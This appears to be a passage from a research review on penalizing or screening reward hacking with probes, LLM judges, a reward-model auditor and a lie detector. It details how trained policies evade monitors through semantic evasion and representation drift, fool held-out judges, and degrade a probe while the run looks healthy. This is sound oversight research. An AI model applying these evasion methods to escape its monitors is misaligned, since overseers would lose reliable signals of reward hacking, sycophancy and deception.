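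The experiments tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that took the policy's activations as input and was trained on unrelated examples of deception. The other was an LLM judge that was given the prompt, the response and a general description of reward hacking, but no mention of the loophole. In the coding environment, the first penalty tested was 3 points for every flagged rollout, which canceled the reward for a correct program, but most runs still ended in hacking.

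To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors because the missed hacks have nothing in common.

The size of the incentive to hack also matters. Assuming that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average with the 90% monitor, and an honest attempt earns about 1.25. With the 70% monitor, a hack earns 1.4 points and an honest attempt earns 0.65. Before training, the probe caught 51% of hacks in the coding environment and flagged 10% of clean responses, so a hack earned about 2.0 points and an honest attempt about 1.3. Hacking therefore earned more than honest attempts from the start, even without evasion.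 The pattern of errors better explains why the 70% simulated monitor did at least as well as the probe, since the incentive to hack was about as large with both.

Results for different judges support this. In a test before training, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate. After training, the policy monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, and the policy monitored by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although the researchers tested only four. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

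### Two kinds of evasion

A policy can evade a probe by writing text that the probe misjudges (semantic evasion). It can also change its internal representation of the same text, which lowers the probe's score (representation drift). Drift can be measured by running a response through both the trained policy and the original model and comparing the probe's scores.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and drift followed once hacking was common. The drift was concentrated around the layer the probe read, so a probe on a distant layer might have kept working, although it could have had the same weakness to semantic evasion.

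A judge reads only the text, so drift can't affect it directly. Policies trained against the judge surrounded their hacks with more explanation and justification, but each of these traits correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. The policies also evaded judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the judge used as a monitor lost 43% of its accuracy on average, and three other judges lost 30% to 34%. Developers who check a run with a second, similar judge could therefore be falsely reassured.

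### How strongly to apply the monitor

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty was fixed or grew with the monitor's score. They measured each setup's strength as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Stronger setups had fewer runs that hacked (a correlation of −0.65) but somewhat more representation drift (a correlation of −0.24 with the change in the probe's score). When penalties were small or infrequent, the policy learned to hack despite them. With the strongest penalty, which grew with the probe's score up to twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe didn't flag.

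Screening eliminated representation drift in the probe runs but not hacking, because the policy could still find text that the probe misjudged. With judges, screening brought no benefit. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it overrode the tests, passed its own version of them and failed the real tests. Responses that tried and failed to override the tests, or overrode them but also included a correct program, stayed in the update and reinforced the habit. A monitor used for screening should therefore flag attempts as well as successful hacks.

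In one run, a penalty prevented hacking but also damaged the monitor. The researchers had set the probe to flag liberally, and early in training it flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them clean. The share flagged then fell almost to zero as the policy's activations drifted. The probe also got worse at catching a separate set of known hacks, falling from 89% to 48%. Anyone looking only at the responses and flags would have seen a healthy run with fewer and fewer false alarms. Developers can detect this damage by regularly testing the monitor on known hacks.

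### The redesigned monitors

The researchers applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones. In the coding environment, easier problems had reduced the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100% to 60%, probably because the policy could earn more reward without hacking. They also switched the probe from penalizing to screening and used a more capable judge.

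In medical chat, the original probe did not reduce sycophancy. The redesigned probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, but medical performance fell by 1.2 points. The redesigned judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without a loss of performance. Both redesigns brought sycophancy to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole.

The redesigned probe was inaccurate. In a separate test, it caught 75% of sycophantic responses but also flagged 48% of clean ones. If half the rollouts are sycophantic, screening at these rates leaves a set that is 32% sycophantic and discards almost half of the clean rollouts. Developers can accept that loss when rollouts take little compute to generate, but there would be too many flags for people to review.

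The biography results were less consistent. The redesigned judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9 because it caught about 30% of the fabrications that emerged in training. Even with the judge, only 32% of the policy's statements were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole and 11% without a monitor.

The researchers chose the thresholds in both environments using labeled examples of the hack, which developers wouldn't have for a new hack. They also tested only one small model, with reasoning turned off. A larger model might find subtler ways to evade a monitor.

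### An auditor that reads the reward model

Feature attribution would normally examine the reward model instead of the policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that does this in their paper *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their Auditor is a small network that takes the last hidden state of a frozen reward model and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. To train it, they used a second language model, the Hacker, which earns reward both for scoring highly on the reward model and for evading the Auditor.

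Some high-scoring responses from the Hacker may simply be good, so the researchers used a filter to choose examples of exploits:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the answer that people preferred. $C$ is the cosine between two directions in the hidden state, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response. A response counts as a likely exploit if it scores very highly but differs from the rejected answer in different ways than the preferred answer does. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this test could miss a hack that exploits a bias the annotators share.

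They then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on the reward $\tilde R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps about 4%. The penalty varies with the detector's score, which is the form that gives a policy the most information. The formula requires positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero would favor the exploit.

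For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Before this training | Ordinary reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

In the sycophancy experiment, helpfulness was 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 with the ordinary reward, so the policy lost little helpfulness. These measures don't come from the Auditor, so the improvement can't come only from the policy evading it. But gaming of code tests was still almost five times as common as before training, so training still rewarded some exploits.

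The Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82. Among high-scoring responses, it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the genuine ones and missed 5% to 9% of the exploits. Error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so they were probably measured on an easier set. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length bias fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker (0.55 to 0.62), so developers shouldn't assume that a detector trained on one kind of hack will detect another.

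### A lie detector used only for labeling

Developers can also keep the detector out of policy training and use it earlier, when they collect preferences for the reward model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) tested this with a simple classifier that read the original model's activations. Simulated labelers chose between truthful and deceptive answers, with a careful labeler handling the ones the classifier flagged and a cheap labeler handling the rest. The labelers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a flagged lie only 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it.

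The detector's mistakes can still affect the policy, because the reward model may learn to favor the lies that the detector misses. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies in its own test data, 34% of the policy's responses were deceptive and undetected for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. The detector can't be the only cause of this trend, because larger models lied less before any of this training. The largest model also had only one run.

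The detector read the original model's activations, so drift in the policy's activations did not affect it. As a check, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe on the trained policy's activations, and the measured rates of undetected deception stayed about the same. The detector was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When it was trained on a different dataset and set to a threshold meant to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. A cheaper version that rejected every flagged answer worked about as well as one that used the careful labeler, even when the detector flagged roughly half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

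The detector had a more serious weakness. It caught nearly all the lies that a model told on instruction, but only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the spontaneous lies were subtle, and some revealed almost as much as the truthful answer. Even so, a detector for reward hacking could fail in the same way if its examples come from a model that was told to hack.

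### What carries over to attribution

None of these experiments used named features of a reward model's score to penalize a policy during reinforcement learning. *IR3* came closest by subtracting the contributions of flagged features while retraining a policy, but those features came from a reconstructed reward. The discussion below is therefore an inference from how the monitors work.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two ways in which training can lower a monitor's score. If $m_\theta(y)$ is the score for response $y$ and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, then

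$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[m_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[m_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, m_\theta(y)\big]$$

The term with $\log \pi_\theta$ changes which responses the policy writes, while the other term changes the score a given response gets. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the $\log \pi_\theta$ term. Even then, if the monitor reads the policy's own activations, those activations can drift, because every update changes the weights that produce them. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score, but Wong and colleagues found substantial drift under the same condition.

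A frozen reward model has its own weights, which don't change when the policy is trained, so the same text always produces the same hidden state and the same attribution. Representation drift therefore has no direct counterpart here, but semantic evasion does, because the policy can still learn to write text whose attribution is wrong.

Subtracting an attribution from the score creates a new fixed reward, and the policy can exploit any error in it. Suppose open praise raises the reward model's score by 0.4 points and the method attributes all 0.4 to flattery. Tacit agreement with a false claim raises the score by 0.3, but the method attributes only 0.05 to flattery. After the subtraction, praise adds nothing to the reward, but tacit agreement still adds 0.25. If the policy switches from praise to tacit agreement, the points attributed to flattery fall by 88%, but flattery's actual contribution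 to the reward model's score falls by only 25%. The policy could also shift to a feature that isn't on the list, as in bias substitution.

Results from the simulated monitors suggest that an attribution method whose errors are larger but unrelated to the wording may hold up better than one that is usually accurate but always misses the same kind of flattery. Before using attributions in training, developers could look for such blind spots by training a policy to earn reward from flattery while keeping the attribution to flattery low, as the Hacker did with the Auditor.

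The argument about drift depends on the reward model staying frozen, but some developers retrain it in rounds on new human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization tends to decrease with each round, although the performance gains also shrink. Each round also changes the hidden states that an SAE or concept direction reads. A fall in the points attributed to flattery could therefore mean that the policy flatters less, that the new reward model rewards flattery less, or that the old feature no longer detects it. To separate these effects, developers would have to score a fixed set of responses with both reward models and probably refit the features.

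If the reward model shares weights with the policy, each policy update can change the attribution of the same text, and representation drift becomes possible again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues. Refitting the probe on current activations can help, and Fel and colleagues recovered the target concept this way in most of their settings. Another solution is to run the policy's text through a frozen copy of the shared model and read the copy's activations, as *Drop the Act* (2026) does for a probe that judges reasoning. In Fel and colleagues' experiment on harmful responses, a fixed direction in a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and it left the trained policy easier to monitor.

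Developers also have to decide which checks to keep out of training. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on validation, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when kept out of it. For example, developers could penalize rollouts using an SAE scorecard and use counterfactual rewrites only to check the results.
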